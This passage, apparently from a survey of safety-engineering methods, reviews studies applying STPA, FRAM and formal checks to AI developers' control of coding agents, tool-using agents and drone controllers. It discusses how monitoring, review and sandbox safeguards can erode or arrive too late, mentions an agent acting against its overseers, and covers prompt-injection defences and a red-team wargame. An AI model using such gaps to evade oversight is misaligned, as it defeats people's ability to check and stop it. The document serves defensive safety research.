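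22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

The two analyses together found 30 hazards, so both may have missed about eight others. This estimate assumes that a hazard found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The true number missed is higher if some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are obscure, and lower if the two methods direct attention to different kinds of hazard, as their designers intended.

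## Hazard analyses of AI developers and AI systems

The researchers who compared methods on brakes and wheel assemblies had older analyses to compare with their new ones. Analysts who study AI companies seldom have an older analysis, and many have to work from published documents. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used published documents to apply three methods to a generic developer of advanced AI rather than a real company.

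The developer's staff use a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks largely by itself. The researchers wanted to know how such a company could lose control. By their definition, this happens when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure and model testing in time to prevent serious harm.

They assumed that the company already had safeguards similar to those that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe. People review the agent's code before it is merged into the company's shared code, other AI models monitor the agent's sessions, and some of its work takes place in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain any damage. They examined what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

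The researchers chose not to estimate probabilities because there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to count. They also rejected FTA, FMEA and HAZOP because they considered them poorly suited to harm that builds up gradually or comes from interactions between parts that each work correctly. Since they didn't try these older methods, the study can't show that the methods would have found fewer hazards.

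### STECA: looking for gaps in a plan

STPA works best once a design has some detail. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, proposed STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) for the earlier concept stage. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions affecting safety while a project is still a concept. Ordinary methods offer little at that stage. For example, one early analysis of a new air traffic system listed "human error" and "coding error" as causes of hazards, but these apply to nearly any system and give a designer nothing to change.

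STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes in ordinary language who will run a system and how. Analysts first identify losses, hazards and constraints, as in STPA. They then work out from the text, for each control loop, who makes the decision, what carries it out, what it acts on and how the decision-maker learns the result. From this they draw a control structure and check it for three kinds of gap: a loop with a part missing, a safety constraint that nobody is responsible for, and controllers who share a task but have no way to coordinate.

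Fleming and Leveson tried this on a US air traffic plan in which computers would calculate each flight's path in space and time, from gate to gate. One constraint is that aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart en route. An analyst would check the plan to see who must notice that two paths come too close, and who then decides which aircraft must change course. If the plan assigns that decision to both the pilots and the ground controllers, or to neither, the designers can correct it before anyone writes software.

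AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer, using companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and descriptions of their AI models, as well as the laws that apply to the companies. The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 rows. Each row lists a controller, a command, what the command acts on and the feedback returned, or notes that one of these is missing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

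Public descriptions of the technical safeguards were fairly full. There the open questions were mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of new code. Descriptions of who governs those safeguards were much thinner, and four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive systems the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of AI, and summarising it every quarter
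- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The researchers also could not find out who writes and updates the rules for four technical safeguards: access controls, the list of commands the agent may run without approval, the automatic security tests and the sandbox. This matters because reviewers look at one code change at a time, so a hundred small exceptions to the rules could each pass review without anyone considering their combined effect.

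The researchers also report that one named officer can widen the use of a model, by approving temporary deployment before a full audit, while nobody has the matching authority to narrow it. Their own table weakens this finding, because another row has the same officer making decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The remaining gap is narrower: nobody is assigned to withdraw a model that is already in use and no longer trusted, which is the pause on the list above. The table also states no source of feedback for either of the officer's decisions, a gap the researchers discuss less. In Ashby's terms, the officer can affect the system but may be unable to observe it.

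A controller missing from an early concept is a design flaw, because only the plan exists, but a working company may have a controller that does not appear in public documents. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they planned a second pass to check each requirement against research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, then mark it as met, violated or unknown. They do not report how many requirements received each rating, so the 50 gaps are best read as questions for companies to answer.

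Merging several companies into one model may also combine features that no single company has. The delay of about half an hour before human review comes from OpenAI's account of its monitoring, while the weekly review of roughly thirty summaries comes from Anthropic's. Merging can hide gaps too, because a post appears filled in the model even if only one of the companies has named an officer to it.

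### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure, whose three controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. Together, the controllers have seven commands, such as stopping the agent, changing its permissions or writing code. The researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions.

The longest discussion is of a stop command that comes too late: the safety team shuts down a copy of the agent, but only after it has produced something harmful. In one loss scenario, the team knows it should act, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. The two scenarios need different remedies, because letting the duty officer stop the agent without approval would solve the first problem but wouldn't help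 if the warning hadn't arrived.

The published accounts suggest how long the delay could be. Monitoring takes place after a session ends, and in the accounts that give a figure, human review follows about half an hour later. If the agent takes a harmful step in the first minutes of a six-hour session, a person might not see it for almost six and a half hours. Cutting the half-hour to ten minutes would save only 20 minutes. Holding back the agent's changes until the review is complete would help far more. The researchers include this option in their constraints, which require the company to slow the agent down or hold its output if it works faster than its overseers can respond. Some safeguards block risky actions immediately, so the delay matters for the actions they let through.

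The STPA is incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. They left the timing cell blank for the agent's system commands, although an agent could do harm through timing alone, for example by deleting an old backup before anyone has checked the new one. They also link the late stop to three hazards but omit the best match on their list, an agent that works faster than people can detect and correct its actions.

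A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions, and the researchers checked them. The scenarios were too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure, so another copy of the model sorted them into 35 general types, such as "diffusion of responsibility". The researchers warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. A person checking a draft can remove a bad scenario more easily than notice a missing one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and lists several hazards, including the release of a report with unresolved errors.

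### FRAM: when ordinary variation adds up

Someone using STPA looks for commands that would be unsafe. FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is for cases in which every safeguard works roughly as intended but their combination still leads to a bad outcome. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first described it in 2004. According to *Introduction to FRAM*, the method grew out of the view that successes and failures both come from how people adjust their work to current conditions.

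Analysts describe a system as a set of functions, or activities that somebody or something carries out. They don't start with a hierarchy of controllers, and the *FRAM Handbook* (2018) rules out assuming in advance how the system is organised or what causes what. Each function has up to six aspects. The examples below use a reviewer who decides whether to accept a change to a company's code.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
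|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it works on | A proposed change |
| Output | The result | An accepted change in the shared code |
| Precondition | What must be true before the activity starts | The automatic tests are running |
| Resource | What the activity needs or uses up | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What guides or limits the activity | Review rules and a risk score from the monitor |
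| Time | Deadlines and other limits on timing | The release date |

The analysts connect two functions when the output of the first supplies a different aspect of the second. They then describe how each output normally varies, for example by arriving late or being less precise than usual, and look for places where several variations could reinforce one another. Hollnagel took the word "resonance" from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go very high. Finally, the analysts suggest ways to monitor and damp the variation.

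The delivery drone could have an accident of this kind. A packer rounds a parcel's weight down slightly. A busy technician sends out a battery at 85 per cent charge, which the rules allow. A planner has lengthened the route slightly because of noise complaints. Each of these is harmless on most days, but on a cold day with a headwind, together they leave the drone without enough power to land properly.

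Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI developer with six functions. In the four main ones, a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, the company reviews the code and adds it to the shared codebase, and a monitoring team checks what the agent did. The other two functions supply computing infrastructure and set policy. In the resulting diagram, policy affects all four main functions, so a weakness in policy spreads to all of them. Monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so its risk score may not reach the reviewer until the code is already in use.

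### Safeguards that weaken together

The researchers used this model to derive four patterns in which control could deteriorate without any single failure. In the one they call correlated control drift, the company begins with strict rules for its agent. The rules slow staff down, so they ask for exceptions, which nobody later removes. The monitoring team deletes alert rules that have never caught anything real. The agent produces more code each month, but the number of reviewers stays the same, so each change gets less attention. Then a new AI model replaces the old one, and nobody revises the agent's standing instructions.

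Each of these decisions is sensible for the person who makes it. However, they all respond to the same pressures, namely the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so the safeguards weaken at the same time and in the same direction. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that automatic tests, human review and monitoring each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss the same change is:

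0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

After a year of small concessions, each misses two in ten:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Eight times as many harmful changes now get through, although no team has seen its own error rate more than double. The true increase could be larger, because checks that become less strict for the same reasons may also start to miss the same changes.

The FRAM model is less complete than this account of it. Carlucci and colleagues left out reviewers' time because they considered it always available, but the drift they describe depends partly on reviewers running short of time. They also left out preconditions and deadlines, so their final table uses four of FRAM's six aspects.

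Another pattern, codebase saturation, is a loop that repeats with every task:

1. The agent writes code, along with tests and explanations of what the code does.
2. Reviewers accept the work, and it joins the shared code.
3. The agent reads the shared code before its next task and takes it as a guide.
4. Reviewers and tests compare the new work with what is already there.

Suppose the agent tends to leave out a limit on how long a user can stay logged in. The agent also wrote the tests, so they don't check for the limit. At first, a reviewer might notice that the new code differs from older code written by people. A year later, most of the code lacks the limit, and a change that included one would look unusual. By then, the agent has unintentionally helped set the standard by which people judge it. For this hazard, the analysis requires people to establish and maintain the tests independently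 of the system being tested.

The remaining two patterns are quicker. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. When a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, the explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to find. More time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer would still be checking the code against that explanation.

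All four patterns are plausible, and the first is familiar in large organisations. But FRAM is meant for people who can watch the work being done, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how it is supposed to be done. They state that they have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs. They did discard two others, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

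Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that companies can track, including the share of the agent's activity that is monitored, the time taken to respond to an alert, the amount of code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Current laws on publishing safety frameworks don't generally require such figures. Because the details could help an attacker, the researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. A more direct test would be to submit harmless but deliberately flawed changes every month and record which checks caught them.

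FRAM also fits AI awkwardly. It assumes that machines are steady and people are variable, but a coding agent varies as a person does while working at a machine's speed, so the researchers had to set that assumption aside. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an attacker or an agent working against its overseers. It has no way to represent someone who watches the safeguards weaken and waits to exploit them.

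### Commercial pressure and a delayed shutdown

A late shutdown had already appeared in an earlier analysis by Mylius, who applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case. The safety case covers an AI company that uses an agent of uncertain trustworthiness for research involving confidential code. In 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but they mentioned no systematic method.

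The most useful result concerns the company rather than the AI. When considering timing in STPA, the analyst examines what would happen if the responsible team shut the system down too late. In Mylius's loss scenario, the team discovers a security incident but lets the agent keep running because important research is unfinished. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Everyone persuades themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the decision-makers underestimate the harm from a leak relative to the harm from a delay. Better monitoring alone would not fix these problems, because the team already knew about the incident.

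Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is limited, because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive and nobody analyzed the same system with an unstructured method for comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "late" to "shut down the system" would probably have reached the same discussion. STPA's contribution was a reason to include managers and their authority in the diagram in the first place.

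The analyses by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues cover similar companies, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the analyst. Both list six losses, and four are much the same: stolen intellectual property, damaged reputation, lost money and legal trouble. Mylius adds lost research productivity and lost operating capacity, while Carlucci and colleagues add breaches of the company's ethical standards and the loss of human control over its infrastructure. Mylius lists at least 18 hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues list eight. Both analyses include a shutdown delayed by people who have reasons not to act. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the analyses were not fully independent, because Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's earlier paper and thank Mylius for comments on theirs.

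Neither list includes harm to people outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left it out because they treat such harm as a loss to society, which they consider a separate, higher level of the system. This keeps the diagram manageable, but a company following their list would count lost revenue as a loss and leave out injuries to the public. Those injuries would go unanalysed unless a regulator carried out the analysis for the higher level.

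### From weekly reports to military decisions

Other analysts have studied particular AI systems rather than whole companies. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) examined a program at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, which advises American space programmes. The program reads managers' weekly reports and looks for problems that could affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One language model flags paragraphs that are negative in tone. Another compares the negative paragraphs from different customers, and any that are at least 65 per cent similar go to a person for review.

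One hazard the analysts identified lies outside both models: managers may leave bad news out of their reports. Better software would not reveal a shortage that nobody had written down. The analysts proposed a control loop in which the chief engineer's office trains managers to report problems and receives counts of the negative items from each source, so that a manager who never reports any would stand out.

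Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and derived more than 100 remedies. They report 69 loss scenarios involving unsafe control actions and 86 others. The category counts they give for the 69 add up to 83, which is inconsistent unless some scenarios belong to more than one category. Thirty-nine of the scenarios come from writing exactly three for each control structure, so the total depends partly on how many control structures they drew.

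One remedy would not work as written. It is meant to keep the program from missing too many risks, but it sets a requirement for the true negative rate, the share of harmless paragraphs the program correctly ignores. A program that ignored every paragraph would score 100 per cent and miss every risk. Another row of the same table has the right measure, the share of real risks detected, so this was probably a slip, but counting the remedies would not reveal it.

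Long lists of hazards also cause practical problems. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), an analysis by the non-profit research organisation MITRE for the US Defense Department, covers programs that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes an answer. Charnetzki and Pomales found that even experts struggled to list hazards from a blank page, and that long lists overwhelmed the managers and users who had to set priorities. They reduced the hazards to six typical scenarios, including a malicious user who gets the program to write harmful material, and a user who relies on the program too much or too little.

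Charnetzki and Pomales suggest tests for each scenario. In their fictional example about business intelligence, the highest-rated scenario was a poor answer that nobody notices. Testers with full access can check whether the search finds the right documents, whether the answer agrees with them, and whether users spot bad answers. A team with little access can at least consult published test results for the underlying model. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Mylius connects hazards to tests in the same detail. However, Charnetzki and Pomales took their hazards from existing literature, so STPA helped them to organise known problems more than to discover new ones. Their diagram also runs in a straight line from a question to an answer, a decision and a possible harm, with safeguards in between, which is close to the chain of events that STAMP was meant to replace.

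Security engineers have also adopted the method. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, analyzes a decision-support system that combines generated text with predictions. The talk's summary lists three unsafe control actions: outputs that skip validation, feedback that arrives late when time is short, and interfaces that erode operators' trust. By the definitions in the *STPA Handbook*, the last two are reasons why somebody might give a bad command, not control actions. The mistake matters little if the analysts go on to identify the command, but otherwise they can't say which decision would go wrong. The summary contains no results, and Harguess is an executive at a company that sells AI assurance.

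The system in that talk was "representative", and both MITRE's example and the chat monitor that Barrett and colleagues analysed were fictional. Rismani and colleagues chose their medical cases partly because they could work closely with the systems' developers and ask about design decisions. Analysts with such access can find out whether a feedback channel is missing from the system itself or only from its description.

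### A wargame with a separate red team

An outside check on completeness is rarer. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham describe one they arranged at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The system analysed was a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a military base, with AI agents that let one person supervise them all. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, which knew only part of the design, used a modified version of the method to plan attacks.

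The teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards also largely matched, except that the defenders had not listed a drone becoming uncontrollable. The attackers then proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

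Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate and prepare for attacks. The totals alone are not enough to judge how much this helped, because they don't include how many of the ten attacks that at least partly succeeded were among the 11 the defenders had missed. If all ten were, every attack the defenders foresaw failed, and foresight was extremely valuable. If only five were, attacks succeeded at least partly about as often when the defenders foresaw them (5 of 10) as when they didn't (5 of 11), so foresight made almost no difference. The study also had no blue team using a different method, so there is no way to tell whether foreseeing 10 of 21 attacks is a good result.

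It is nonetheless the clearest evidence among these studies that a careful analysis of an AI system can miss about half of what an opponent would try. The share missed may be even higher, because both teams used versions of the same method and could have overlooked the same things. The successes and failures also came from a wargame, and Walsh and colleagues say that some defences need practical testing before anyone can judge them.

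The quality of a hazard analysis depends on skill in applying the method as well as on the method itself. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe being hired to audit a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The analysis had fallen short of its sponsor's expectations even though the team was very talented.

Mylius proposes that AI companies test STPA themselves in a small trial. One or two people would learn the method over a few weeks, interview the staff who know a particular system, and compare their loss scenarios with the risks the company had already identified. They would record the cost of the work and the severity of anything new. The trial would use inside knowledge instead of public documents, but it would share a weakness of the wheel-brake comparison, in which STPA had the advantage of being applied second. A company could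 correct for this by having another pair of people spend the same number of weeks repeating its existing process on the same system.

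## Simulation tests and formal models

A hazard analysis produces a list of constraints, but someone must still check whether the system meets them. In 2026, one group of researchers wrote constraints for an AI agent in formal logic and used a computer to search for violations. Another group tested a learned drone controller in simulated wind and counted how often it got past a tree.

### A calendar agent that says too much

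Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use the example of a language model agent that resolves calendar clashes with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment, although nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked.

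To anticipate such cases, the researchers adapt the first steps of STPA. They list the stakeholders and what each of them values, then invert each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The people invited to the meeting value timely news, so another is a late notice. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth preventing, and write requirements. For the calendar agent there are two:

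- Notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else attending.

This is a light version of STPA. It has no control structure, so it would not reveal, for example, that nobody is responsible for reviewing tools that staff later add to the agent.

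### Two rules that can collide

Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into rules about tool calls, because a program cannot check whether an email is discreet. The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. Event details are private to the people attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and an email must exclude whatever its recipient may not see. The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule, which requires one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

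Information-flow systems commonly attach to each piece of data the set of people who may read it. Text derived from two sources gets only the readers that both have in common. Bob may read about the meeting but not the appointment, so for text based on both:

{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

An email to Bob containing that text is forbidden. But the agent read both events before it wrote anything, so a strict system has to treat every later sentence as derived from both, including "our meeting is now at 3 pm". The information-flow rule then forbids the email that the ordering rule requires.

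Developers can settle such conflicts with four kinds of instruction, which Doshi and colleagues call tiers:

| Tier | What happens | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The system always refuses | Private details go into an email to someone not entitled to them |
| Require | The agent must act | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allow | The agent acts without asking | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval |
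| Ask | The user decides | An email would include private information |

One cautious policy they mention is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would stop the leak, but also most of the required notifications. It is better to hide the appointment from the model before it writes to Bob, or to use a fixed template with a space for the new time. Even the template reveals to Bob that the user is busy at noon, and somebody has to decide whether this is acceptable.

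### Labels that the tools do not yet supply

The rules depend on knowing which data are private. Agents often connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every MCP tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far its output can be trusted. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the system asks the user.

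The Model Context Protocol (MCP) currently offers only optional hints, such as whether a tool is read-only or might destroy data. In March 2026 the MCP project warned developers that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, and advised them to rely on network controls or sandboxes where they need a guarantee (Model Context Protocol, 2026). GitHub and OpenAI had by then drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but the July revision did not add them (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In the meantime, a company can label its own tools. For tools from outside the company, Doshi and colleagues suggest buying only from trusted vendors or requiring certified labels.

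### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, the language Jackson had used to check Leveson's example. Their model contains the tools, the steps of a task and the labelled messages that pass between them. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to receive it. Alloy then searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length, a technique called bounded model checking.

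Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules, including private data in an outgoing email, and found none with them. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and email the attendees. This matters because a system that refused every call would also never leak.

The search is far more thorough than ordinary testing. With three tools, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of eight calls, and a computer can try all of them, whereas a tester might try twenty. But a search limited to eight calls cannot rule out a failure that takes nine. For example, the agent might copy the appointment's title into the notes of a shared meeting and quote those notes in an email much later. Alloy will not find this sequence if it takes more steps than the limit. Doshi and colleagues do not state their limit, but most mistakes in such a small design would probably appear within a few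 steps.

A longer search would still cover only the formal model, which contains no language model and no real calendar. The result carries over to a working agent only if three conditions hold. First, the labels must be correct, because the rules let the agent email a private appointment mislabeled as public. Second, the list of hazards must be complete. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might delete an important event, which a check for leaks would not detect. Third, something outside the agent must intercept every action before it takes effect.

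The last condition is easy to meet for an agent with three tools but hard for one that can run arbitrary programs. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing tests of enforcement cover the agent's tool calls but not indirect routes, such as a second program that the agent starts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" to mean that a guardrail enforces fixed conditions, or keeps a risk below a bound under stated statistical assumptions, not that the agent is safe in general.

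### Most rules turn out to be simple

In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the calls. Three of them then joined a larger study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which applied fixed rules to an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an agent for medical records. The researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements. Only five of those needed information-flow or ordering rules. For most of the others, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

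The medical agent had no safety policy, so the researchers made one. A language model wrote 50 requirements, and an automated STPA tool produced another 5,138 candidates. Because that was too many to use, they took a random 4 per cent, had a model merge these into 77, sampled 20 of the 77, and ended up with 38 separate requirements after splitting and removing duplicates. Random sampling kept their own preferences out of the policy, but it also excluded most of what the hazard analysis found, so the policy cannot satisfy the condition that the list of hazards is complete.

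Without the guardrails, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, even though the rules were in their instructions. Hong and colleagues inferred a rate of zero with the guardrails, rather than measuring it, because the code that defined a violation also blocked it. For medical records, they had programmed 23 of the 57 relevant requirements, so a run that counted as safe could still have broken many of the other 34.

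The evidence on usefulness is better, because the benchmarks scored it separately. The in-car assistant completed 72 per cent of its tasks with guardrails and 59 per cent without. No agent did worse with guardrails. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why the system refused a call can try a permitted one.

Programming rules by hand takes time, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports a way to translate the same 88 medical requirements automatically, covering more of them than the 23. The comparison measured how much the translated rules blocked but not whether the agent could still do its job, so an overly strict translation would have scored well.

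### What information-flow rules cost

Researchers have mostly tested information-flow rules against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and can answer narrow questions about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting.

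Later systems use variations of this idea. In *SPA* (2026), the agent plans before it reads untrusted data. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against a policy written in the proof language Lean. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) places its checks at the MCP connection, much as Doshi and colleagues had envisaged, and combines information-flow rules with ordering rules.

| Study | Successful attacks or forbidden calls, without and with the rules | Tasks completed, without and with the rules |
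|---|---|---|
| *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* | 152; 0 | 70–99%; 41–59%, depending on the type of task |
| *SPA* | 4 in 949 runs; 0 | 53%; 29% |
| Kravchenko and colleagues, office tasks | 30–39.5% of runs; 0 in 600 | 90–92.5%; 88–90% |
| *LEANGUARD* | At least 33 forbidden calls; 0 | 72.7%; 70.9% |

The findings of zero successful attacks are weaker evidence for these defences than they appear. For the FIDES test, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels were therefore perfect for those attacks, and the test did not measure how well a developer would label data without knowing the attacks in advance. In *SPA*, the information-flow rules stopped four attacks but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept. Both studies used the AgentDojo benchmark, which Kravchenko and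 colleagues left out because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence.

Newer systems interfere less with the agent's work because they offer it a way forward after a refusal. If the agent in APPA needs an untrusted web page, it can open a temporary copy of itself to read the page. The copy may return only a few fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the system then discards it. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed this option from one model's office tasks, completion fell to 56.5 per cent. When they removed the suggested remedies instead, it fell to 35 per cent. The rate of successful attacks stayed at zero in both cases.

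Kravchenko and colleagues' comparison with FIDES also shows why the list of hazards matters. In the same office tasks, 26 to 35 per cent of attacks succeeded against FIDES because the policies they had written for it, though enforced correctly, did not cover details such as the exact recipient or the order of approvals. They saw no successful attack on their own system in 1,320 runs across two benchmarks. They caution that this does not prove attacks impossible, and the runs repeated only 44 different tasks.

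Many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. The number of approvals an agent needs therefore matters as well as the number of tasks it completes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these requests in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With one model, a basic agent needed about 48 approvals over the whole benchmark, the same agent with information-flow rules needed 32, and FIDES needed 19, all with similar completion rates. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, finished 59 per cent of tasks without any approval, against 24 per cent for the basic agent. This supports Doshi and colleagues' hope that users would need to confirm only the doubtful cases. However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues assumed that a person would catch every attack that reached them.

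Labels that spread too widely remain a problem, as with the email to Bob. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. In a test with one model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. None of the 34 attack calls got through. But its estimates can be wrong, so part of the guarantee becomes probabilistic again.

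### A drone that learned to fly

Rules of this kind suit an agent that acts through a few distinct calls. A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning turns sensor readings directly into continuous movements, and there is no step at which it announces that it will now avoid a tree. *RL-STPA* adapts the hazard analysis to such a controller:

| Ordinary STPA | Version for a learned controller |
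|---|---|
| Define losses, hazards and constraints | Unchanged |
| Draw the control structure | Divide the mission into phases and test each one separately |
| Find unsafe commands | Find unsafe behaviour in each phase: missing, mistimed, too weak, too strong or out of place |
| Explain why they might occur | Disturb the simulation and see which conditions go with failures |
| Write constraints for the design | Set limits on where the drone may fly, or change its training and repeat the tests |

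The researchers trained a simulated quadcopter for 20 million time steps to deliver a package in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the package within 0.5 metres of the target. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but reported results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point on the other.

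| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone succeeded 90 per cent of the time with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers conclude that it is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those it was trained on.

Their results do not support this. Even in still air with one tree, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is the first hazard on their list. They did not count this as a loss scenario because the drone got past, but that does not show the flight was safe, just as the ferry's arrival at Zeebrugge with its bow doors open did not show that the crossing was safe. At 4.5 metres per second, inside the supposedly safe range, one flight in 20 failed.

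The sample is also small. The researchers describe 20 flights per scenario, and a drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would still complete 20 flights in a row about once in 20 attempts:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

An aircraft could therefore pass every test in calm air and still have a failure rate that no delivery company could tolerate. A few thousand simulated flights would narrow the range of plausible failure rates considerably without risking anyone.

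More simulated flights would not make up for what the simulation leaves out. The method provides for faulty sensors, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles, but the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees. The researchers accept that real flights may reveal failures that their simulator cannot produce. Replacing the control structure with phases of flight also leaves people out of the analysis. In an ordinary STPA, an operator's lack of wind readings would be an obvious gap, but a list of phases has no place to record it.

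The explanations are also weaker. The researchers attribute most failures in medium wind to avoidance movements that were too weak or too strong, but a loss scenario should explain why the drone moved that way. They blame too little wind in training, which is plausible, and they added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so there is no evidence yet that the cycle of analysis and retraining makes it safer.

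### A guarantee or a sample

The Alloy result covers every sequence of calls within its limit, including ones that the language model would never choose, and it does not depend on what the model has learned. This is a great advantage when an attacker picks the conditions, because twenty safe flights are then little evidence that the next one will be safe. The check blocks a forbidden call however the attacker words the request, as long as the attacker cannot change the labels or get around the check.

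The drone test, by contrast, examines the trained controller itself and can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. It is also more practical when refusing to act is dangerous. Blocking the agent's email seldom hurts anyone, but a rule that blocked a drone's next movement between two trees would need a safe movement to replace it with.

Engineers can use each kind of evidence to correct weaknesses in the other. Better wind tests could establish a wind-speed limit, and a simple program outside the learned controller could block take-off above it. For the calendar agent, staff could test the assumption about labels by checking a sample by hand. If they checked 500 private appointments and found that five were marked public, the company would know that the guarantee fails to protect roughly one private appointment in a hundred.

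## Language models as hazard analysts

Even a small STPA can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 commands, which can need up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Somebody has to write each one, link it to a hazard and a loss, and revise the links when the design changes.

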